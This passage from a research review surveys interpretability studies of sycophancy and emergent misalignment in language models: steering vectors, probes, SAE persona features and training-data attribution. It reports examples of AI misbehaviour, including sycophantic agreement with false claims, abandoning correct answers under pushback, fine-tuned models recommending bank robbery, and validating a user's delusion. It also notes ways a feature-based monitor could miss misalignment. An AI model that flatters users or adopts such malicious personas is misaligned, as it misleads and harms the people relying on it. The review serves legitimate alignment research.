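Vennemeyer and colleagues, whose study supplied the example of 18 − 12, looked for the separation in the activations. They compared three behaviors. If *c* is the user's claim, *y* is the model's answer and *t* is the correct answer, the definitions are:

- **Sycophantic agreement:** *y* = *c*, but *c* ≠ *t*.
- **Genuine agreement:** *y* = *c* = *t*.
- **Sycophantic praise:** the response contains exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the claim is correct.

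The first two definitions make sense only if the model knows the correct answer. Besides setting thresholds for probability and accuracy, the researchers' knowledge filter requires the correct answer to stay ahead of the alternatives under every rephrasing of the question. It also limits the model's uncertainty to an entropy of 1.5 nats. That limit is loose on its own, since a model split evenly among four answers would pass, so the other requirements do most of the filtering.

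The questions came from nine datasets, one of simple arithmetic and eight of factual statements, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. The researchers wrote the praise themselves and inserted it before the answer. They introduced the user as a mathematics professor at Caltech, so that calling the user brilliant over 18 − 12 could only be flattery. They also included phrases such as "perfectly adequate", which resemble praise but aren't flattering, to keep the direction from tracking only certain words.

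For each behavior and dataset, they computed a difference of means at every layer, using the activation at the end of the response. They took the main direction shared by the nine datasets and compared it between behaviors. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.6 at layer 20 and 0.07 at layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 35. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both, with a cosine similarity below 0.2 at every layer.

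Classification errors changed across layers in the same way. In early layers, a classifier labeled 42% of the sycophantic agreements as genuine but almost none as disagreements. In late layers, it labeled only 7% as genuine. The model therefore seems to represent whether a response agrees with the user before it represents whether the agreement is correct.

Steering was selective too. Without it, the model agreed with nearly all the true claims and none of the false ones. Adding the vector for sycophantic agreement made the model accept false claims but hardly changed its agreement with true ones. Subtracting the vector for genuine agreement reduced agreement with true claims but hardly changed responses to false ones, and the praise vector mainly changed praise. Across Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the target behavior changed on average 7 to 37 times as much as the most affected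 other behavior. These are averages of ratios, so a few layers with almost no side effects can raise them a lot.

The researchers also removed each behavior's directions from the activations. The classifier could then no longer detect that behavior in later layers, but it could still detect the other two. Steering toward one behavior still worked after they removed the directions for the others. The geometry was similar in four more models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

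The effects were much smaller on more natural questions. In a set based on common misconceptions, a user might ask what lies beneath Denver Airport and suggest a secret military base. Qwen3-30B agreed with false suggestions in 49.8% of its answers. Subtracting the sycophancy vector, at eight times the highest strength used in the main experiments, lowered this rate by 4.5 percentage points and the rate of genuine agreement by only 0.2. But genuine agreement started at about 6%, so it had little room to fall. If the two rates are comparable, the first drop is more than 20 times the second in percentage points but only about 5 times in log-odds (about 0.18 versus 0.035).

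### Two traits, or agreement plus truth?

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that these behaviors have distinct representations rather than coming from a single agreement bias. However, separate features for agreement and truth could produce the same results without any feature specific to sycophancy.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The second is *s* if the response is true and −*s* if it is false, where *s* measures how strongly the layer represents truth. The four possible kinds of response are then:

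| | True response | False response |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | (1, *s*), genuine agreement | (1, −*s*), sycophantic agreement |
| Disagrees | (0, *s*) | (0, −*s*) |

If all four are equally common, subtracting the mean of the other three from sycophantic agreement gives the direction (2/3, −4*s*/3). The same calculation for genuine agreement gives (2/3, 4*s*/3). The cosine between them is

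(1 − 4*s*²) / (1 + 4*s*²)

In early layers, where the model has not yet computed whether the response is true, *s* is near 0 and the cosine is near 1. When *s* reaches ½, the cosine is 0. The measured cosine falls from 0.99 to 0.07, which fits this account.

The selective effect of steering also fits this explanation. Adding the sycophancy direction would push the model toward both agreement and falsehood. Both pushes favor repeating a user's false claim, but they oppose each other when the claim is true, so genuine agreement may hardly change. Adding the same direction when the user has made no claim would help distinguish the explanations. If the model then started giving false answers, that would indicate that the direction contains a general push toward falsehood.

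The result for praise is limited in a different way, because the researchers added praise to true and false responses alike. The direction for praise should therefore be nearly unrelated to agreement, as would the direction for any other phrase inserted independently. To measure the effect of steering, they had the model complete "you are" and classified the adjective it chose. These tests show that a model can represent and produce praise separately from agreement, but they leave open whether a model that chooses to flatter a user is also more likely to accept the user's mistakes, and for the same reason.

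Vennemeyer and colleagues explain how earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole even if the behaviors are separate. In their account, a difference of means computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behavior, so steering with it can shift all of them at once.

### Facts and opinions

Agreement itself may also be more than one trait. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong opinion and the assistant replies with a more neutral view. In both, the user then pushes back with a phrase such as "That's not correct", and the model writes the next reply.

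The researchers borrowed their test from cognitive science, where the best evidence that two processes are distinct is a double dissociation, in which either can fail while the other stays intact. For each kind of sycophancy, they trained a probe and built a steering vector, then tested both on the other kind. Probe scores in the table are the chance that the probe ranks a random sycophantic example above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Steering effects are the largest changes in the rate of sycophancy.

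| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe, on facts / on opinions | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Opinion probe, on opinions / on facts | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Factual sycophancy, own vector / other vector | 68 / 64 points | 22 / 11 points |
| Opinion sycophancy, own vector / other vector | 80 / 82 points | 59 / 19 points |

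In Gemma, the two kinds of sycophancy look like one trait. In Llama, they are partly separate. Probes and vectors for one kind lose much of their effect when applied to the other, but each vector still changed the other behavior somewhat. This can happen even when the cosine between the vectors is near zero, because two vectors at right angles can both push the model toward the same answer.

The common direction in Gemma may partly represent a stock apology, because Gemma often gave in with phrases such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" A classifier that saw only the text of Gemma's responses scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, almost as high as the probes. For Llama, the text-only scores were lower, at 0.88 and 0.84.

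Treating the two kinds of sycophancy separately helped a little in Llama. With a single combined vector, Baez and colleagues could get sycophancy down to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions without spoiling too many responses. With two vectors at separately chosen strengths, they reached 9% and 7%. Some of this gain could come from having two settings to adjust instead of one.

### Broader traits and modes

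Sycophancy could also be a mixture of broader traits, in the way that psychologists describe a person's conduct by combining scores on a few dimensions. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, proposed this using HEXACO, a personality model with six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. For instance, sycophancy might be approximately

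*v*(sycophancy) ≈ *v*(agreeableness) − *v*(conscientiousness)

Different mixtures of traits could lead to the same agreement. One proposed mixture combines flexibility and sentimentality with low curiosity, which should produce warm agreement. Another combines social self-esteem and patience with low modesty, which should produce strategic flattery.

Their first measurements, on four small Llama and Qwen models, do not support the simple formula. The sycophancy vector was most similar to the one for extraversion and had little or no similarity to the one for conscientiousness. It also resembled the one for honesty-humility, although people who flatter to get what they want score low on that trait. The researchers suggest that modesty, one part of honesty-humility, may explain the resemblance. They also say their example texts need more variety, since a lively style shared by the extraverted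 and sycophantic examples could make the vectors similar.

These results are only cosine similarities and don't test behavior. A stronger test would build the mixture from the trait vectors alone, without any sycophantic examples, and check whether it changes sycophancy as much as the usual vector does. The mixture would also need to change sycophancy more than random mixtures of the same length do.

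In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), the same researchers, Jain, Yost and Abdullah, later used the HEXACO personality model to define three modes of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval, and giving way to avoid conflict. They presented Gemma-2-9B with 948 situations under a neutral system prompt and under a prompt for each mode, then subtracted the neutral activation from the activation for each mode.

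A linear probe could tell the modes apart perfectly from layer 14 onward. A judge model working from the text was less accurate, picking the correct one of five conditions 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But each mode had its own system prompt, and a model could hardly follow those prompts without representing some difference between them.

The researchers therefore repeated the test without these prompts, using situations designed to produce each mode, and the probe was still 96.7% accurate. But the situations also differed in content. For example, one involved flattery and another a risk of conflict. As Jain and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may be detecting regularities in the text rather than anything like a motive. The modes could be a single tendency to agree, plus a record of what prompted the agreement.

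Other results from the same study support a large common component. The strongest directions for the three modes were nearly parallel, and the modes mostly relied on the same attention heads. Of the 96 heads examined, 26 mattered more for warm agreement than for the other modes, but none was specific to flattery or conflict avoidance. Adding a mode's eight main directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift in behavior for flattery, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing such directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of setting the whole layer to zero. The directions can therefore produce a mode without being necessary for it.

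### Attention heads and later layers

Several studies have looked for the components behind one form of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when a user asks, "are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers, and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 51.7%.

Probes could detect these reversals throughout the network, with an accuracy of 99.6% in one layer of Gemma's residual stream. But steering the residual stream barely changed how often Gemma reversed. Steering a small set of attention heads in the middle layers lowered the reversal rate to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama. Steering those heads with random vectors lowered Llama's rate to 42.7%, so about a third of its improvement may come from disturbing the heads in any direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation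 Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) also failed to find a direction that could control whether a model gives in.

While the model generated its second answer, the influential heads attended mostly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology, so they may help complete a reversal that has already begun. Genadi and colleagues also compared their directions with ones that promote truthful answers. The average cosine similarity was −0.22, and steering toward truthfulness made answers more accurate without reducing reversals. This is some evidence that resistance to pushback involves more than a truth feature, at least in this setting.

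When the user states an opinion before the model answers, the change seems to occur later in the network. *When Truth Is Overridden* applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B and found that the user's wrong answer became dominant around layer 19. The model never strongly favored the correct answer in these cases, so the opinion seems to have prevented that preference from developing, even though the paper's title describes truth being overridden. Replacing the activation at layer 32 with one from a prompt without the opinion reduced sycophancy by 36%. But layer 32 is the model's last, so this result can't show where in the network the answer was determined.

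In three models, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that the heads that matter for sycophancy overlap with those that matter for lying. A head's importance for one behavior correlated with its importance for the other at 0.49 to 0.93. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), which looks for the components that carry a user's stated opinion, objects that the first paper's method contrasts correct opinions with incorrect ones, so it probably finds heads that respond to truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues' two kinds of agreement are ambiguous in the same way.

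Some researchers place sycophancy within a broader mechanism. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that factual sycophancy is an error in how a model uses its context, with too much weight given to the user's position. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) attributes many biases to one mechanism, formed in pretraining and changed in later training, that carries cues from the prompt to the answer. In support, it cites findings that training a model to resist some biases partly protects it against others.

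*When Truth Is Overridden* reports that claims of expertise changed no model's rate of sycophancy by more than 4.4 points, although a model weighing evidence sensibly should give a professor's opinion more weight than a beginner's. Stating the belief in the first person instead of attributing it to someone else raised the rate by 13.6 points on average. The mechanism behind sycophancy toward stated opinions therefore seems to respond more to whether the user holds a view than to the user's reasons or authority.

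### One mechanism, several, or only a label

Testing every intervention on every form of sycophancy would help decide between these views. Suppose researchers find a component by studying pushback on facts, and removing it lowers the log-odds of factual sycophancy by 2. If sycophancy has one mechanism, the log-odds for opinions, praise and emotional validation should also fall by about 2, while warranted agreement stays the same. Gemma's results for facts and opinions come closest to this pattern, but the fact and opinion conversations used the same pushback phrases and did not test praise.

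If sycophancy has several mechanisms, removing the component behind one form should leave the other forms almost unchanged, each of which should have its own component. Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering results fit this pattern, but agreement and truth features could also produce it. Llama's results for facts and opinions fall between this pattern and the one expected from a single mechanism.

If "sycophancy" is only a label, each form should have more in common with some behavior outside sycophancy than with the other forms. Giving way on facts might use the same attention heads as accepting a correction from a document, and flattery might use the same heads as general enthusiasm. Training against one form should then not change the others. The work on in-context updating and the persistence of social sycophancy in GPT-5 give some support to this view, but neither compares the forms in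 enough detail to confirm it.

Different forms of sycophancy could have the same cause and still be separate traits. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% of experts agreed that training on human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy, and *ELEPHANT* found that preference data implicitly reward social sycophancy too. But such training could strengthen several unrelated mechanisms. Shared attention heads are also weak evidence for a single trait, since Izawa and colleagues found that the same three heads contributed most to all six traits they studied, including several that have little to do with sycophancy.

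The results so far best fit several mechanisms that share some parts, with the amount of overlap varying between models. Transfer between facts and opinions is weak in Llama, which is hard to explain with a single mechanism, but strong in Gemma, which is hard to explain if sycophancy is only a label for unrelated behaviors. The question is much more open for praise and emotional validation, because both the internal studies and the 70 papers in the review have concentrated on agreement.

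## Can features found by comparing models or answers explain a broad tendency?

Researchers usually find a direction for sycophancy by writing sycophantic text or prompting a model for it, so the result depends on their idea of the trait. They can instead compare two versions of a model, or two answers from one model, and look for the internal features that differ. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on coding answers with security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

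In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Narrow training had changed the model's answers to a wide range of unrelated prompts, so researchers need to explain a shift in disposition.

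Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define such a shift as the change in a behavioral measure between two versions of a model. They argue that an explanation has to compare the two versions, because studying only the later one can't show what the training changed. They also call for placebo controls. Any further training alters a model's activations, so researchers need to separate the changes that produce the new behavior from those that any training would have caused.

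### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues measured misalignment with 44 prompts, such as requests for health advice and a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. For the internal comparison, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version, then used it to read the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The search had four steps:

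1. They averaged each feature's activation over the 44 prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and subtracted the first average from the second.
2. They ranked the features by this increase, averaged over nine models trained on obviously incorrect answers, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features and adjusted the strength for the most promising ones, so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment.
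4. They interpreted the ten by reading the texts on which each was most active.

The researchers also subtracted the ten features in the misaligned models, which reduced misalignment.

Each feature's number is its rank in the second step. Feature #10 had the strongest steering effect. None of the nine features ranked above it reached the final list, although #573 did. The size of the increase was therefore a rough filter, and a powerful feature ranked below 1,000 would never have been tested.

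### The toxic persona

In pretraining text, feature #10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it is also strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), particularly those that ask the model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues call it a persona feature because it seems to represent a kind of character with consistent traits, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

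The increase in this feature's activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across the training subjects tested. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, though the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character, so strengthening that character helps the model predict the fine-tuning data. This also brings out the character's other behavior. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the chains of thought of some reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad answers.

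However, the toxic persona does not account for every misaligned answer. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers, some versions became incoherent and gave misaligned responses, but feature #10 was barely active. The researchers think this is a different phenomenon. The perfect separation therefore holds for one way of making a model misaligned, and a monitor based on this feature could miss misalignment that arises in other ways.

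Even within emergent misalignment, different features produce different misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona feature made models recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Compared with models trained on subtly wrong advice, those trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers and showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior. "Misalignment" thus seems to be a mixture that varies with the training data, and "sycophancy" may be one too.

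Ranking features by how much their activity increased also leaves out any that became less active. OpenAI's follow-up to this work, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that features associated with being a helpful assistant counteract emergent misalignment. A model could therefore become misaligned partly because these features become less active.

### From activation to attribution

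Two members of the team, Dupre la Tour and Mossing, later identified a more basic problem in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025). The features whose activations change most need not cause the behavior, so the first step may discard the most important causes. The method also requires two closely related models, only one of which shows the behavior.

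Their alternative estimates how much each feature contributed to an answer the model actually gave. Let *a*ₜ be the activation at token *t* of the prompt, *ā* the average activation over many prompts, and *d*ᵢ the direction of feature *i*. Let *g*ₜ be the gradient, with respect to *a*ₜ, of the answer's log-loss, which is lower when the answer is more probable. The feature's attribution is

δᵢ,ₜ = −(*g*ₜ · *d*ᵢ)((*a*ₜ − *ā*) · *d*ᵢ)

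This approximates how much the loss would rise if the feature's component returned to its average value. A feature scores highly only if it is unusually active on the prompt and its activity makes the answer more likely. The first factor is zero when the feature has no effect on the answer, and the second is zero when the feature is at its average level.

To focus on one behavior, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample two answers to the same prompt, one with the behavior and one without it, and subtract a feature's attribution for the second answer from its attribution for the first. Suppose the feature's component is 3 at some token and its average is 1. If the gradient along the feature is −0.2 for an answer that flatters the user, the attribution is −(−0.2) × (3 − 1) = 0.4. If the gradient is 0.1 for a frank answer, the attribution is −0.1 × (3 − 1) = −0.2. The difference, 0.6, estimates how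 much the feature raises the log-odds of the flattering answer over the frank one. The researchers average these differences over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of answers.

The researchers tested the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and become broadly misaligned, and the other sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The first test used 35 pairs of answers and the second used 148. In each test, they took the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution and the 100 with the largest differences in activation between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They then steered with each of these features and had GPT-5 grade the resulting answers.

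In both tests, more of the features chosen by attribution could steer the model toward or away from the behavior, and their average effect was larger. This is good evidence that attribution is the better filter. The ranking can still miss features, because it relies on linear approximations and because pairs can come only from prompts that the model sometimes answers each way. Prompts on which the model always flatters therefore contribute nothing, as with the gradient of a trait's rate. The method also measures features only while the model reads the prompt, so it would miss one that becomes active after the answer has begun. That could matter for reversals under pushback, where Genadi and colleagues found that influential attention heads attend to the model's own apology.

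### One feature behind two traits

The same feature had the largest difference in attribution in both tests, and steering with it increased each behavior more than steering with any other feature tested. Adding it to an aligned model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, since the model in the first test had shown no misaligned behavior.

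The feature is most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and the words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature and say its role in two such different behaviors is surprising.

A feature with this much influence over both traits is not specific to either, so it can't explain why one model became malicious while the other validated its users. The feature might make a model's responses more extreme, while the prompt and other features determine whether the model threatens or agrees. If so, an explanation of validation would have to include those other features too.

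The overlap might also come partly from strong steering, because an incendiary endorsement of a user's belief would probably count as undesirable validation whatever caused it. Researchers could test this by steering with the feature on both sets of prompts and measuring both behaviors each time, along with unrelated ones such as dramatic writing. The 53% and 40% figures measure the effect of adding the feature, which may differ from its contribution without steering. To measure that contribution, researchers would also need to remove the feature from the validating model and see how much validation remained.

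### The search repeated in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the original search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They improved the comparison by fine-tuning each model twice, once on harmful answers and once on good answers in the same field. Subtracting the changes produced by the good answers from those produced by the harmful ones cancels the effects of learning about medicine, law or security in general.

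For each model, the researchers picked about 30 of the features that shifted most, choosing those whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. About 20% of these caused misalignment when added to an aligned model. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, had already found some of the Llama and Qwen features by a different selection method.

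The size of a feature's shift did not correlate with its steering effect in any of the models, which supports OpenAI's correction. In three models, the researchers also steered with 50 random features from the same top-200 lists. The best rates of coherent misalignment averaged 0.2% or less for these features, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked ones. Choosing features by their descriptions therefore helped, but most features that looked relevant still had little effect.

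A feature's power to induce misalignment also didn't predict whether removing it would help. Removing the strongest inducers in Qwen and Gemma 2 didn't consistently restore good behavior across the three fields. These features can produce misalignment, but they may not have caused it in the fine-tuned models. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had suppressed sometimes greatly reduced misalignment. In Llama, adding a feature for statements about being an assistant cut misalignment after medical fine-tuning from 22.9% to 1.7%.

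### Blocking the features during training

Steering changes a model after it has learned a tendency. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) instead tested whether a model would still become misaligned if training could not strengthen the relevant features. They selected 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B that could be steered to induce misalignment in the original model and to reduce it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model whenever one of these features moved beyond its original level in the harmful direction.

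The researchers found the features in a model trained on bad financial advice, then penalized them while training on six other kinds of bad data. Misalignment fell by 93% on average, while success at the intended task, such as giving bad legal advice, fell by only about 4%. Penalizing random features, or the features that shifted most, reduced misalignment only partially at best. This is stronger evidence than a steering result, because the 20 features were evidently part of how ordinary fine-tuning spread misbehavior from one subject to others.

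With longer training, however, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty. As the trained model generated answers, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced its activations at the penalized layer with the original model's, and the misalignment disappeared. The cause was therefore already present at that layer, outside the 20 features. When they repeated the search, they found new features in the same layer that could steer misalignment, and penalizing both sets kept the rate of misalignment lower.

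These results show that a model can acquire much the same disposition through different features, although the new features may not have mattered before the penalty pushed training toward them. Jain and colleagues likewise describe the representation of sycophancy's modes as redundant. A list of features may explain why one model has a trait without describing every way a model could have it.

### Tracing a trait to its training data

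If fine-tuning strengthens characters that a model already knows, the features for those characters should come from pretraining. To look for their likely origins, Vetter and colleagues took one million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ranked them by the average activation of each of 23 features that induced misalignment. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic or mocking commentary on many subjects.

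They then fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for one of its features. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the documents carried a relevant signal. But training on this human-written text did not make the models coherently misaligned, even after the researchers cleaned it and reformatted it as questions and answers. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

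Answers that a language model wrote based on the same documents had a clearer effect, producing up to 10.4% misalignment in Gemma 3 with less than 10% incoherence. Answers based on random documents produced only up to 4.0% in the same setting, so both the content and the form or phrasing mattered. Strengthening a persona feature is evidently not enough to change the assistant's behavior. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may need to link the persona to the assistant role.

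This search shows which documents activate a feature, but not which ones the model learned it from. The original training data are not public, so the researchers used another collection of web text instead.

Influence functions address the causal question more directly, at least for fine-tuning data. They estimate how a quantity φ would change if training gave one example *z* slightly more weight:

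influence of *z* on φ = −∇φᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L*(*z*) is the training loss on the example, *H* describes the curvature of the total loss, and the gradients are with respect to the model's weights. Researchers usually take φ to be the loss on one test answer. This has the same problem as explaining a single answer, because the method may favor training examples that share incidental words with that answer.

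*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how training examples affect the model's activation along a trait direction, rather than the loss on a test answer. In one example, a misaligned model answers a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentions identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions identified training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food as the most influential. When the target was a direction for "evil", the most influential examples were about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

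To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples from four datasets, each half harmful and half benign, and retrained the models. This lowered the trait more than removing examples chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole set. They report broadly similar results for sycophancy.

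The full calculation took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. Measuring only each example's activation along the trait direction took 57 seconds and often worked nearly as well, but it sometimes failed completely when the training data had little to do with the trait, as when the data were faulty mathematics solutions and the trait was evil. Both methods can also miss data that teach a form of the trait that the chosen direction doesn't capture.

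### What narrow training leaves behind

These emergent misalignment experiments all use models trained on a single kind of data, which may make the features unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after narrow training, using ordinary web text unrelated to that training. They averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens over 10,000 texts. They then translated these averages into words and also used them for steering.

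The differences showed what each model had been trained on. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the associated words included "stocks" and "investments". Steering a model trained on false facts about baking made it write about recipes. The researchers gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to identify the training objectives of 33 test models. It got the general objective right for 91% of them, while an agent that could only chat with the models was right for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

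Minder and colleagues warn that this success makes such models poor stand-ins for ordinary ones. Because the training examples all share a theme, a model can reduce its loss by representing that theme even when it processes unrelated text. Mixing in one ordinary document for every ten training examples made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the objective. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

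This is another reason a large change in activation may have little to do with a disposition. A feature for finance could become more active on all 44 evaluation prompts just because the model was trained on thousands of answers about finance. The same fact limits what we can conclude from these studies about sycophancy, which usually develops during broad training on many kinds of conversation. Wang and colleagues say their case was relatively easy because they already knew the behavior, could detect it readily and compared models separated by only brief training.

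### Features that rise with the degree of sycophancy

Researchers can look for sycophancy features by comparing answers that are sycophantic to different degrees, instead of comparing models. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) began with a response that Llama 3.1 8B wrote under an instruction to be neutral. They had the model rewrite it three times to be more sycophantic, and three times in the opposite direction. A feature qualified as sycophantic if its average activation never fell at any step from the neutral response (level 0) to the most sycophantic rewrite (level 3). They expected this rule to exclude features that merely accompany sycophancy at one level.

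A separate judge model rated the responses from −10, for extreme rejection of the user's view, to 10, for extreme sycophancy:

| Level | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | −9.2 | −8.5 | −5.8 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.5 |

The supposedly neutral responses were already quite sycophantic, and by far the largest change came between levels −1 and 0. The rule for sycophantic features ignores that step, so it selects features that intensify sycophancy once it is present and may miss those that start it. The rule also requires that a feature's average not fall from level 2 to level 3, even though the judge's rating fell. It is a fairly weak filter as well. If a feature's four averages came in random order, they would rise steadily one time in 24, so about 2,700 of the SAE's 65,536 features would pass by chance.

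A simple classifier using the selected features sorted responses into rejecting, neutral and sycophantic with at least 98.3% accuracy, including on new topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 60–64% when asked to judge the text. But responses were labeled by the level of sycophancy the model had been told to write, so a judge lost points for recognizing a "neutral" response as sycophantic. A judge that labeled every "neutral" response sycophantic and made no other mistakes would score 67%.

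Steering is a better test of whether the features affect behavior. Bohacek and colleagues scored answers for three forms of social sycophancy: emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. Setting the selected features to zero gave an average score of 0.33, meaning a third of these forms were present. The score was 0.43 with a persona vector and 0.33 with the best anti-sycophancy prompt. However, 0.33 was the best result from ten versions of the method, which scored as high as 0.48, and the test used only 50 scenarios. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the advantage over the persona vector is about twice its standard error, without correcting for the choice of the best of ten versions.

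## Is a trait represented the same way when the model plays another role?

Researchers usually extract a trait direction while a model answers as its default helpful assistant, or as that assistant with one trait made stronger or weaker. But some of the most worrying sycophancy appears in conversations where the model no longer behaves like that assistant. In one test conversation, a simulated user became convinced they were discovering a new kind of machine mind, and mentioned that their family was concerned. Qwen 3 32B replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." If a model represents sycophancy differently in such conversations, a direction extracted from ordinary questions and answers might fail to detect it, and steering with that direction might have a different effect.

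*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports this conversation and proposes a measure of how far a model has moved from its default character.

### The Assistant Axis

The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and swarm, and had a language model write five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, the model under study answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model separated answers that fully adopted the role from those that showed some of it but still identified as an AI, and the researchers discarded the rest. For each role, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each group's answers, which produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

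These vectors vary along relatively few directions, with 4 to 19 principal components explaining 70% of the variance. Characters like the bard and the ghost were at one end of the main component, and the evaluator and the consultant were at the other. The roles fell in almost the same order along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant's average activation lay within 3% of one end of the range on this component, but nearer the middle on the others.

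Lu and colleagues therefore defined the axis directly as a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the vectors for fully adopted roles

At the middle layer, the difference of means had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the main component in every model. The paper recommends using the difference of means for other models, because their main component might represent something else.

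They also repeated the procedure with 240 traits in place of roles. In Qwen, the vectors for transparent, grounded and flexible pointed toward the assistant end of the axis, and those for enigmatic, subversive and dramatic pointed away from it. The default character differs somewhat between models. Gemma's most resembled the vectors for calm and methodical, while Llama's resembled those for diplomatic, patient and supportive. A model can have all of these traits and still agree with users too readily, so a position near the assistant end doesn't rule out sycophancy.

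The components of this persona space accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat data. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the answers.

### Which conversations move a model away

To see when models leave their default character, the researchers had three frontier models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the default in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The researchers call this persona drift, and it happened in all three tested models with all three simulated users. Models tended to stay in their default character when asked for checklists, edits or technical explanations, and to leave it when users made emotional disclosures or demanded that they reflect on their own nature.

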